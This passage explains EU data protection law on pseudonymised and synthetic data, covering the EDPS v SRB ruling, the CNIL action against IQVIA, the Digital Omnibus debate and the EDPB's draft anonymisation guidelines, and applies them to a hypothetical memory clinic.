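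In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with codes in place of names isn't personal for everyone in all circumstances. Whether it is personal can depend on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying people. In this case, the agency that deals with failing banks had sent people's comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes. The agency could link the codes to people, but Deloitte didn't have the key. The agency still had to tell people about the recipients of their data, because that duty depends on whether the agency itself could identify the commenters when it collected the comments.

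The ruling could help a developer who receives coded records from a hospital, but it doesn't make all coded data anonymous. IQVIA, a health data company, relied on the ruling when the French regulator, CNIL, examined two of its databases, which drew on about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors. CNIL held that the data was only pseudonymous, so the data protection rules applied (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *CNIL Fines IQVIA EUR 5 Million Over Health Data*). Tens of millions of people were affected, according to CNIL's *Health data*.

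Meanwhile, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission had proposed adding a test based on each organisation's own means to the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Within weeks, a leaked text from the member states dropped the change, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the member states' compromise of 21 May also left it out. The GDPR reforms were still under negotiation in June 2026.

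The most detailed guidance on synthetic data, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), is still a draft. The EDPB published it in July and took comments until 30 October. Under the draft, data is anonymous if no combination of details is unique to one real person, nobody can link the data to other information about the same person, and nobody can infer anything meaningful about a particular person from it. Data that fails any of these three tests needs further analysis before anyone can call it anonymous.

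The EDPB suggests testing for inference by comparing two versions of the data, one made with a person's record and one without. If an inference about that person works equally well with both, it comes from the population and doesn't count against the data. This test is very close to the definition of differential privacy, but the legal standard is that identification must be unlikely enough to be insignificant in reality, and no particular value of epsilon determines whether the data meet it.

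Whether the profiles count as personal data also depends on who can see them. In one of the draft's examples, a research institute keeps a table of diagnoses under tight security. Friends could recognise patients in the table, but the institute concludes that friends are extremely unlikely to get hold of it. The memory clinic can't make that argument if it puts its profiles online, where Ruth's neighbours can read them. If they can identify her, the clinic must treat the whole set as personal data unless it separates her profile from the rest.

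Regulators encourage developers to use synthetic data. In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, the EDPB tells companies to consider it before they collect personal data from the web. But making anonymous profiles from real records is itself a use of personal data, so the clinic needs a legal basis for it and, because these are health records, one of the GDPR's exemptions for sensitive data. It needs both before it generates the first profile, even if the finished set is fully anonymous.
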